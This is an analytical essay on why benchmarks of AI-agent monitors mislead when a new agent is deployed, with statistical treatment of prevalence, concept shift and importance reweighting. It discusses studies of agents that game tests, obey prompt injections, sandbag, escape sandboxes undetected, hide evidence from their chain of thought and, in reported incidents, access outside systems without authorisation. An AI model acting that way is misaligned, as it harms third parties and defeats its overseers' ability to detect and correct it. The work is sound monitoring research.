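The mix of failures in ordinary use is hard to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, and nobody has verified that they happened. A language model sorted them into categories, putting 43.4% under agents doing more than the user wanted, 17.2% under destructive actions and only 1.2% under tampering with tests. One report can fall into several categories, so the shares across all categories add up to more than 100% and cannot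 be used directly in the recall formula. The shares also reflect what users notice. A deleted database is hard to miss, but a user may never look at tests that all pass.

The false positive rate likewise depends on the mix of harmless runs. Felicia and colleagues tested the same monitors on a second, larger set of synthetic runs. The GPT-4.1-mini monitor's false positive rate rose from 5.6% on the first set to 36.4% on the second, while StaticGuard's fell from 77.8% to 18.6%. They explain that the clean runs in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the detection patterns, which made those runs artificially easy for StaticGuard and artificially hard for GPT-4.1-mini.

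They therefore treat the smaller set, which came from new templates, as unbiased, though there is no evidence that a real agent's honest work would resemble it more closely. The GPT-4.1-mini monitor's recall was also lower on the larger set, at 62%. With the larger set's figures, the monitor's projected precision at 8.1% prevalence would be 13%, not 60%.

### Longer runs

New agents often take on longer tasks than their predecessors, so their trajectories are longer. This is also a covariate shift, since a harmful act is just as harmful after hours of ordinary work. The clearest evidence of how length can affect a monitor comes from the cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues built. These probes read users' prompts rather than agents' trajectories, so their error rates don't carry over directly, but monitors that read trajectories probably fail in the same way.

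Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts only. They then tested them on other harmful requests placed before, after or inside large amounts of ordinary code. They made their long harmless prompts in a similar way, and those averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An "attention probe" missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long attacks.

The cause is dilution. Suppose a simple probe scores each token and flags the prompt if the average score is above zero. A harmful request of 200 tokens, each scoring 5, averages 5. If 900,000 tokens of ordinary code follow it, each scoring −1, the average drops to almost −1. A real probe that averaged scores this way missed 99% of the long attacks. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but the small weights of hundreds of thousands of other tokens add up.

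One remedy Kramár and colleagues tried was to train the attention probe on long prompts as well, which worked but took 22 times the computing resources. Another was to use only the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging, so that harmless text could not dilute the signal. As a compromise, they also tried averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
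|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

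The ten-token windows nearly match training on long prompts with a small fraction of the compute, but they only fix the problem of length. The same probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Length also does not harm every monitor in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long ones. Someone who had tested these classifiers only on short attacks would have had no reason to expect such different results.

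Using the highest-scoring tokens causes more false positives on longer texts, because harmless text has more chances to score highly by accident. That probe flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 7.8% of long harmless ones. Monitors that check an agent's actions one by one have the same problem. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n harmless actions is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 5% for 10 actions and 39% for 100. Errors in a real run are probably correlated, which would make the increase less steep, but a false positive rate measured on short runs will still tend to underestimate the rate on long ones.

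*StepShield* provides some evidence from agent trajectories, though its longest runs have only 20 steps. Felicia and colleagues found that, among the rogue runs the GPT-4.1-mini monitor caught, it flagged 71% of those with 3 to 8 steps at the first harmful step or within three steps after it, compared with 47% of those with 15 to 20 steps. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, because a longer run has more steps at which a flag would count as too early or too late.

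Extra length can also help a monitor. It did on HINTBench, where the later steps often contained further signs of failure, whereas the code that Kramár and colleagues added contained none. A new agent's longer trajectories could help or hinder a monitor, depending on whether the extra steps show more of the misbehaviour or only ordinary work.

### What is visible without labels

Length is the easiest of these changes to see. Anyone with a new agent's trajectories can count the steps and tokens, list the tools and commands, and compare the results with the benchmark. A large difference is a good reason to distrust the old score, but it doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low, or by how much. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite read the same long prompts, but only Flash-Lite did badly.

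Prevalence leaves an indirect trace in the flag rate, the share of all runs that the monitor flags. Since the flag rate is recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence), it follows that

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the monitor with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, a flag rate of 8.3% implies a prevalence of about 4.1%. The method is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms. A flag rate of 5.64% implies a prevalence of 0.8%, but if the true false positive rate is 5.5% rather than 5%, the prevalence is about 0.2%.

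The failure mix is the hardest to see. Reviewers who read the flagged runs learn only which cheats the monitor caught, and these over-represent the types it catches well. In the earlier example, where the new agent's cheats divide 20/40/40, special-casing makes up 40% of all cheats but only 20% of the caught ones. Reviewers can't infer the mix from the flag rate either. If the agent cheats in 10% of runs and the false positive rate is 5%, the change from 80/15/5 to 20/40/40 lowers the flag rate from 13.3% to 10.4%. The flag rate would fall by the same amount if the mix stayed the same and the agent cheated in 6.5% of runs instead of 10%.

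## Changes in what the visible evidence means

Under a covariate shift, the correct label for any given trajectory stays the same. This assumption holds only if the trajectory contains everything that determines the label, and often it doesn't. Suppose a coding agent changes the expected answer in a failing test and writes, "The specification changed last month, so this value is out of date." The edit is a harmless repair if the specification did change, but a positive if the agent invented the change to make the test pass. A monitor that cannot open the specification receives the same words and the same edit in both cases, even though the correct labels differ.

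No monitor can label both correctly from the text alone. It can only go by how often such a note is true, and that depends on the agent. Let v be the evidence the monitor sees and y the correct label. Going from an old agent to a new one is a concept shift if

P_new(y | v) differs from P_old(y | v) for some v

The change comes from facts the monitor can't see. If h stands for those facts, such as what the specification really says, then

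P(positive | v) = sum over h of P(h | v) × label(v, h)

where label is 1 for misbehaviour and 0 otherwise. The rules on what counts as cheating are the same for both agents, so label(v, h) is fixed. What the new agent changes is P(h | v), how often each hidden fact lies behind the same visible evidence.

Suppose an old agent and a new one each cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs. Both write the note in a tenth of their honest runs, but the new agent also tends to write it when it cheats.

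| Agent | Cheats with the note | Honest runs with the note | Share of notes that go with a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 2% |
| New | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40% |

A monitor developed on the old agent would reasonably treat the note as a sign of honesty. If it ignores every run with the note and catches 90% of the other cheats, its recall is 88% on the old agent and 36% on the new one. A change in prevalence alone would also alter the last column, but predictably, because the note would still multiply the odds of a cheat by 0.2 (2% divided by 10%). In this example, the multiplier itself rises from 0.2 to 6.

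More recordings of the old agent do not help. Among its runs with notes, the 2% share that were not honest is uncertain by about three percentage points with 92 notes and about 0.3 with 10,000, but a more precise estimate is still wrong for the new agent. Giving the old runs with notes more weight, to match how often the new agent writes them, would not help either, because 98% of those runs would still be honest. Someone has to label the new agent's runs or give the monitor the missing evidence, in this case the specification, so that the two trajectories no longer look identical to it.

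### Anthropic's incident back-test

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security exercises that had internet access because of a configuration error. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of three of the incidents to see what they would have flagged. One was an offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the run and a second stage filters its flags. Another was the auto-mode classifier, which judges actions before they run. The table gives the share of each agent's actions that the monitors would have flagged or blocked.

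| Agent | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Auto-mode classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 1% | about 50% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 50% | not reported | 55% |
| Internal research model | caught, share not reported | none | 7% |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident and caught the other two. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. In a properly isolated exercise, that statement is true and the same actions are allowed, so a monitor that counts the statement as evidence will usually be right.

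The Mythos 5 case does not quite fit the definition of concept shift, because the transcript also contained clear evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to see signs of a real system. A careful reader of the whole transcript could therefore have labelled it correctly. The monitor failed because it relied on the part of the evidence whose meaning had changed.

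The research model's incident fits better. The offline monitor caught this run because the agent eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. With the agent's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged nothing, and Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred. The auto-mode classifier also did badly, perhaps because the run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise and the classifier has instructions to allow those. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise, and the offline monitor flagged about half its actions. Across the three incidents, what the agents wrote about their situation seems to have affected the offline monitor's results at least as much as what they did.

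Other monitors did better, though their results are hard to interpret. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which stop people from using Claude for attacks, flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, even when they saw only the actions. But they flag so much in security exercises that Anthropic doesn't use them there, so a flag doesn't show that an exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox (an isolated environment), catch this behaviour reliably. It gives no rates, and it built those monitors for this kind of failure, so the incidents are not an independent test of them.

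Three incidents are too few to establish a miss rate. Even if they were a random sample, catching two of three would be compatible with a long-run catch rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and catching all three with a rate as low as 29%. The many actions within each run add little information, because a monitor that misjudges the situation will misjudge most of them. The incidents are not independent either, because the same outside partner built all the exercises. A back-test on incidents also can't measure the false positive rate, because it contains no harmless runs.

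A few incidents are still enough to refute the claim that a monitor with access to an agent's reasoning would catch anything this serious. The test also gives fairly good evidence of what caused the Mythos 5 miss, because Anthropic ran the same monitor on the same run and changed only whether the monitor saw the reasoning. Differences between agents or tasks therefore can't explain the jump from 1% to 50% of actions.

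A back-test is weaker evidence about what would have happened after a block, because the recorded agent was never blocked. Anthropic ran a limited number of continuations from the points where auto mode would have stepped in. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the agent had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. A monitor in this scenario should therefore never have treated that belief as reassuring, because finding a feature that appears in every harmful run cannot lower the odds that a run is harmful. But the belief was at least partly correct,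 since the scenario was a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

Such statements are also more reliable from some models than from others. Anthropic measured "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that would stop it from finishing its task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The average over 60 simulated runs was about 2.4 for Claude Mythos Preview, 4 for Mythos 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. A monitor tuned on Mythos Preview's recordings would have given too much weight to Mythos 5's statements, and one tuned on Mythos 5's recordings might give too little to Mythos 5.1's.

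### Detecting the attack or the decision

A monitor can also learn to detect situations in which agents often misbehave, rather than the misbehaviour itself. It will then score well as long as the two occur together. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) studied this with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a calendar entry. "Exposure" means that the agent encounters the hidden instructions, and "commitment" means that it goes on to obey them.

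Sinha's main test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 280 office tasks. In 40 there was no attack, in 99 the model ignored an attack, and in 141 it chose a tool that served the attacker. Each trajectory had three steps, with any harmful tool call at the third. Sinha trained probes on the model's activations in the usual way, to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest.

The probe raised an alarm before the harmful call in all 141 unsafe cases, but it also raised an early alarm in all 99 cases where the model ignored the attack and in 18 of the 40 cases with no attack. Its AUROC was 1.000 for telling attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones, but only 0.672 for predicting, before the call, which attacked cases would turn unsafe.

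The training data explain how this can happen. Every unsafe case contains an attack, so detecting attacks is a cheap way to score better than chance. Suppose a monitor detects attacks perfectly and knows nothing about the agent's decision. It ranks every unsafe case above every clean one and ties with the attacked-but-safe ones, so if c is the share of clean cases among the harmless ones,

AUROC = c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.5 = 0.5 + c/2

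With Sinha's mixture, c is 40/139 and the AUROC is 0.64. If nine out of ten harmless cases were clean, the same monitor would score 0.95.

Sinha then retrained the probes on attacked cases only, so that the presence of an attack no longer helped. The AUROC for predicting the decision rose to 0.763 with the same kind of probe and to 0.853 with a logistic probe, a somewhat more flexible classifier. About half the improvement therefore came with the change of classifier. Sinha repeated the experiment on two other small models, with the original probe under the usual training and the logistic probe after retraining:

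| Model | Usual training: detects the attack | Usual training: predicts the decision | Attacked cases only: predicts the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

The same training recipe produced an attack detector on Qwen, but on Mistral it produced a probe that predicted the decision fairly well and ranked clean cases above attacked-but-safe ones. On OLMo-2, the probe both detected attacks and predicted the decision. So a developer cannot assume that a recipe that produced a useful monitor for one agent will produce the same kind for the next.

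Exposure to the same visible attack also leads to misbehaviour more often in some agents than in others, which is a concept shift by the definition above. On the same 480 attacked cases, Mistral obeyed the attacker in 35% and OLMo-2 in 42%. Qwen obeyed in 59% of a smaller set. Newer agents may be much harder to fool. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent obeyed 2% of attacks, 98% of a perfect attack detector's alarms would be for runs in which the agent did nothing wrong.

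Sinha's other results also bear on monitors that read text. A simple classifier using word frequencies in the visible text matched the best probe, at 0.855, so the useful signal did not require access to the model's activations. But when Sinha prompted Qwen to predict its own next action from the same text, it recognised attacks almost perfectly and predicted its own compliance at only 0.615. A language-model monitor tested on attacked and clean runs could therefore pass by recognising attacks, even if it predicted compliance poorly. Sinha tested only the 7-billion-parameter model judging itself, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would share this weakness.

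Retraining did not make the probes reliable either. On attacks written from other templates, the logistic probe fell to 0.572, while the simpler probe held at 0.756. All three models are small, and all the cases come from one benchmark.

### How much agents still write down

Many monitors rely on an agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) said that reading this text could be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that the advantage might not survive changes in training or continued scaling.

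A model's written reasoning can become less useful as evidence in two ways. The model may solve harder problems without writing anything down, or it may gain more control over what it writes. In March 2026 control still looked weak, as the title of OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* suggests. By December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

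According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A separate test on a wider range of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

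Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The institute measured this by telling models what to omit, and it has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why monitorability changes. Models that predict text better after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, but calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. For example, a model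 that can reason silently for half an hour may still write its plans down.

The system card OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra gives more direct evidence. In passages that The Stack quotes, OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than before, and that it is often shorter and omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

This trend makes the lack of an admission weaker evidence that a run is harmless. Suppose an old agent openly mentions its cheating in 80% of the runs where it cheats and a new agent does so in 30%, while 1% of harmless runs contain something that reads like an admission. An admission multiplies the odds of cheating by 80 for the old agent and by 30 for the new one, so it remains strong evidence. The lack of one divides the odds by about 5 for the old agent but only by about 1.4 for the new one. A monitor that clears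 every run without an admission would miss 20% of the old agent's cheating and 70% of the new agent's. Testing the monitor on the old recordings would not reveal this change, because the agents in them usually wrote their intentions down.

### Monitors that read only actions

An alternative is for monitors to read actions instead of reasoning, because an agent that leaves its thoughts unwritten must still issue an edit to change a test file. This works well when the action itself is plainly harmful. In Sinha's experiment, a simple rule listing the attacker's tools caught every unsafe case once the harmful tool call was visible. Anthropic's offline monitor also did far better on Mythos 5 once the reasoning was removed.

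Reading only actions avoids the agent's misleading explanations, but it fails when an action is harmful only because of something the monitor can't see. For example, scanning a machine for weaknesses is the assigned task in an isolated exercise but an attack on the open internet. That is why removing the reasoning left Anthropic's monitor with no evidence against the research model. METR's results on MALT fit this pattern, since hiding the reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but barely affected the detection of reward hacking.

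Monitoring actions also seems to be getting harder. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the UK institute's tests, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

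The rise from 15% to 45% could reflect more escapes, a higher miss rate by the monitor, or both, because an attempt counts only if the model gets out and goes unflagged. Suppose an earlier model got out in 20% of attempts and the monitor missed three-quarters of those escapes, which gives 15%. A more capable model that got out in 60% of attempts would reach 45% with the same miss rate. The published figures don't separate the two causes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complex actions, so it seems to miss mainly those that need little visible activity.

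A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate any run that either version flags. This would have caught all three of Anthropic's incidents, although the suggestion is made with those results already known. It would also raise more false alarms. If each version flags 5% of harmless runs, the pair will flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

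Running both versions still can't settle a case if the deciding fact appears in neither the reasoning nor the actions. In the three incidents, that fact was whether the exercise was connected to the real internet. A log of network connections would have recorded this regardless of what the agent wrote.

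## Reweighting old recordings to represent a new agent

According to premise 4 of the opening argument, old recordings alone cannot correct for the difference between two agents. Off-policy evaluation methods are designed to make this kind of correction, using data from one policy to estimate how another would perform. For example, a website might use last month's log of adverts shown and clicks received to estimate how many clicks a new way of choosing adverts would get.

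The basic tool is importance sampling, which counts a recording more heavily if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one did. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) shows how to apply this classical technique to agents that take many actions in a row, so that an agent following one policy can learn about many others from the same experience.

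### Deriving the weights

As the opening section explained, a trajectory's probability is a product of the agent's terms, π(action | history), and the environment's terms, e. Suppose the old and new agents do the same tasks with the same tools. If we divide the new agent's probability by the old agent's, every e appears on both the top and the bottom and cancels. What remains is the importance weight:

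w = P_new / P_old = [π_new(a₁ | h₀) / π_old(a₁ | h₀)] × [π_new(a₂ | h₁) / π_old(a₂ | h₁)] × …

A weight of 3 means the new agent is three times as likely as the old one to produce the trajectory. The formula uses only the agents' action probabilities, so nobody has to model how the tools behave.

The new agent's recall is the probability that it produces a flagged positive, divided by the probability that it produces any positive. Each of these is a sum of P_new over trajectories, and P_new equals w × P_old. The recordings already contain each trajectory about as often as P_old implies, so adding up their weights estimates both sums:

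estimated recall = total weight of the flagged positives / total weight of all positives

Take three recorded positives, each with two actions. The probabilities are invented.

| Recording | First action, old → new | Second action, old → new | Weight | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the test file, changes the expected answer | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | Yes |
| Opens the test file, deletes the test | 0.50 → 0.25 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | Yes |
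| Opens the program, special-cases the test | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.10 → 0.20 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | No |

Without weights, recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. With weights, it is (0.2 + 1) / (0.2 + 1 + 3), or 29%, because the new agent favours the cheat that the monitor misses.

Precup and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the number of recordings instead of the total weight. That version is correct on average, but a single large weight can badly distort its estimate. If the monitor had flagged all three recordings here, that version would give a recall of 4.2 / 3, or 140%. Dividing by the total weight is usually more stable, but it introduces a small bias that shrinks with more recordings.

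Both versions assume that the recordings are a fair sample of what the old agent did. If researchers found the positives by searching for words such as "hack", as METR partly did for MALT, the weights correct for the change of agent but not for the bias introduced by the search.

### Long runs

Unequal weights waste data, because a few recordings end up deciding the answer. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

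effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For the three recordings above it is 4.2² / (0.2² + 1² + 3²), or about 1.8.

The usable share of the sample shrinks quickly as runs get longer, because each step multiplies the weight by another ratio. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. At a typical step, the new agent is then up to about a third more likely, or a quarter less likely, to take the recorded action. After T steps, the log weight has a variance of 0.09T. If the weights average one, the average squared weight is e^(0.09T), so the usable share of the sample is e^(−0.09T). For 50 steps that is about 1.1%, so 1,000 recorded positives carry as much information as about 11. A recall of 80% measured on 1,000 positives has a margin of error of two or three points, but with 11 positives the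 true recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 94%. At 100 steps the formula gives less than one recording, so in practice one or two recordings determine the result.

Even these figures are probably optimistic for language-model agents, because one action may be hundreds of tokens of reasoning and code, and each token contributes its own ratio. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token and 200 tokens per action, ten actions leave 0.7% of the sample.

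Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that accurate estimates need roughly e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log weight over trajectories that the new agent produces. In the example, D is 0.045 per step, so the threshold is about 10 positives for runs of 50 steps, 90 for 100 steps and 8,100 for 200 steps. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the result for rare events, where D compares the target event with everything the old process generates. If the old agent cheated in 1% of its runs, getting 8,100 positives takes about 810,000 runs. With far fewer runs, the estimated probability of the event is usually much too low, because the trajectories that should carry most of the weight are missing.

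A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) proves a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate that makes no further assumptions about the environment. The proof covers agents whose decisions depend on everything that has happened so far, which is true of language-model agents. The limit contains the squared weight of the run up to each step, multiplied by how unpredictable the environment's next response is, so it grows quickly when tool outputs are hard to predict.

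Estimating how often a monitor flags a run no later than the first harmful action requires weights that cover only the steps up to that action. In the earlier example, if the harm comes at step 10 of a 50-step run, reweighting keeps 41% of the sample instead of 1.1%.

Engineers who train language models with reinforcement learning face the same problem when they reuse text from a slightly older version of a model. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the product of per-token ratios the theoretically required correction, but adds controls because the product varies so much over long outputs. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that practical systems often cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. In an estimate of a monitor's recall on a new agent, the largest weights belong to cheats that the new agent uses often and the old one rarely tried, so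 capping them would pull the estimate towards the monitor's recall on the old agent.

### Getting the probabilities

Calculating the weights requires the probability that each agent would assign to the recorded text. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (December 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer these probabilities for their chat models. They found one company hosting open models that supported them reliably. Developers can compute the probabilities for their own agents, but outside researchers usually can't.

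The old agent may also be unknown. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) assumes this from the start, since a set of logs can mix several models, prompts and versions. Benchmark text is also not always what the agent wrote. METR had another model edit the reasoning in MALT, so a weight computed from that text would partly reflect the model that edited it. If a benchmark leaves the reasoning out, calculating the probability of an action requires summing over all the reasoning that could have led to it, which nobody can do exactly.

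The environment terms cancel only if the environment stays the same, but new agents often come with new tools, longer time limits or different software around the model. If a search tool returns different results, the weight must include the ratio of the e terms, which nobody knows.

A developer can check the weights by averaging them over all the old agent's runs, including the harmless ones. If the weights are correct, the average should be about one. *Advantage Matching* (2026) plots this average during the training of a language model and shows it drifting away from one, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the model being trained and the software that generated its text. A developer who saw this with a monitor benchmark would know that either the probabilities were wrong or important trajectories were missing, but not which.

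### Behaviour missing from the recordings

Reweighting can't represent trajectories that are missing from the old recordings. Importance sampling therefore requires overlap, meaning that anything the new agent might do must have had some chance of appearing in those recordings. Precup and colleagues ensured overlap by requiring the old policy to give every action a non-zero probability in every situation.

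Language models often meet this condition in theory, because they give almost any text a tiny probability. But if the old agent would use a certain cheat once in a million runs, a benchmark of 10,000 runs will almost certainly not contain it. The effective sample size doesn't show that the cheat is missing either, because it is calculated only from the recordings in the benchmark.

Suppose 30% of the new agent's positives are of a kind absent from the old data, and weighted recall on the rest is 0.90. If r is the recall on the missing kind, then

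recall = 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × r = 0.63 + 0.30r

Since r can be anything from 0 to 1, true recall can range from 0.63 to 0.93. More recordings of the old agent would not narrow this range.

Extra assumptions can narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits the quantity being estimated into a part that the data cover and a part that they don't, and bounds the second part by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose the monitor catches the most similar recorded cheat 60% of the time, and we assume that its recall on the new cheat is within 20 points of that. The range then shrinks to between 0.75 and 0.87. But we can't confirm this assumption from the old recordings, and it is doubtful for language-model monitors. On Terminal-Wrench, changing only the wording around identical commands moved recall by 20 points.

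Another option is to estimate a different quantity, one that the data can support, as *DOLCE* (2025) describes in a survey of such methods. For example, a developer could report that the monitor catches an estimated 90% of cheating of the kinds found in the benchmark, and give no figure for other kinds. This is honest and often useful, but it doesn't show how much of the new agent's cheating the monitor will miss.

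A small number of new runs can help much more than a large number of old ones. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call behaviour that is common in the new policy and rare in the logs an "audit blind spot", and choose extra runs to fill it. They measure the mismatch by

Ψ = sum over behaviours of (new agent's share)² / (share in the data)

and the number of recordings divided by Ψ is an effective sample size. Say the new agent does something in 20% of runs that the old agent did in 1%. Then Ψ is about 4.6, and 1,000 old recordings count as 215. Another 100 old recordings raise that to 237, while 100 new runs that all show the behaviour raise it to 990.

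The method improved accuracy in two simulated control tasks and in a driving study based on real logs. In those settings, a situation is the same no matter who steered the agent into it. That may not hold for a monitor, because an agent that researchers push towards a cheat can write different text from one that cheats unprompted.

### A test on language models

Landesberg and Narayan tried reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They reweighted responses from an old policy, Llama 3.3 70B, to estimate how good the responses of four other policies would be. GPT-5 scored every response, and they used its scores as the ground truth. Each response was a single reply, so the weights covered far fewer tokens than they would for most agent runs.

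| New policy | Effective sample, raw weights | Effective sample, smoothed weights | Old responses typical of the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The first row is a check on the method, because the two policies are identical and the raw effective sample should be 100%. The shortfall means that the computed probabilities were unreliable. Changing only the system prompt reduced the effective sample to 0.6%.

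Smoothing made the weights much more even but did not fix the estimates, contrary to what Landesberg and Narayan expected. The smoothed method put pairs of policies in the right order 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They blame both the unreliable probabilities and poor coverage, and say they cannot separate the two. The last column measures coverage as the share of old responses that look typical of the new policy. By construction, about 90% of the new policy's own responses look typical. They recommend against relying on logged data when coverage is below 70%, and only the identical policy was above that limit.

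The successful method was to generate new responses and score them with a cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, calibrated against a sample of GPT-5's scores. It ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The calibration used the old policy's responses and held for every new policy except the unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful policy still came last, so the error didn't change the ranking.

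### Weighting by type of failure

Monitor evaluations have an advantage over this experiment, in that they need only represent the features that affect whether the monitor flags a run. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) replaces the weight for each action with a weight for its category. For a monitor, the natural category is the type of failure:

w(type) = new agent's share of that type / old agent's share of that type

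In the earlier example, the shares of test edits, redefined equality and special-casing went from 80/15/5 to 20/40/40. The weights are therefore 0.25, 2.7 and 8, and 1,000 old positives have an effective sample size of about 230, regardless of run length. The estimate is then the failure-mix formula with the new agent's shares.

This reweighting relies on an assumption called "no direct effect": once the task and the category are fixed, the particular action does not affect the outcome. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the assumption unrealistic and propose an estimator that needs a weaker one. For monitors, "no direct effect" means that the monitor catches a given type of cheat equally often whichever agent commits it. It fails if, for example, the new agent loosens tests where the old one deleted them. Splitting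 test edits into finer types makes the assumption more plausible, but it leaves fewer recordings of each type and requires estimating the shares of more types from labelled runs of the new agent.

### Doubly robust estimation

Another repair combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, developed it for single decisions such as choosing an advert. In the notation used here, the estimate is the average over recordings of

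prediction for the new agent + w × (actual outcome − prediction for the recorded action)

The estimate starts from the predictions, and the weighted term corrects their errors wherever there are data. It is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right, which is why it is called "doubly robust". If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. For example, if the predictions are 10 points too high and the probabilities are off by 20%, the bias is about 2 points. Using the predictions alone would give a bias of 10 points, and using the weights alone would give a bias of about 16 points if the true value is 80%.

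To apply this to recall, a developer would estimate the rate of flagged positives and the rate of all positives, then divide the first by the second. At each point in an old run, the developer would have to predict how likely the new agent is to end up with a flagged positive, and how likely it is to end up with any positive. This is harder than predicting clicks because the developer can easily get a monitor's verdict on any given text but doesn't have the new agent's text.

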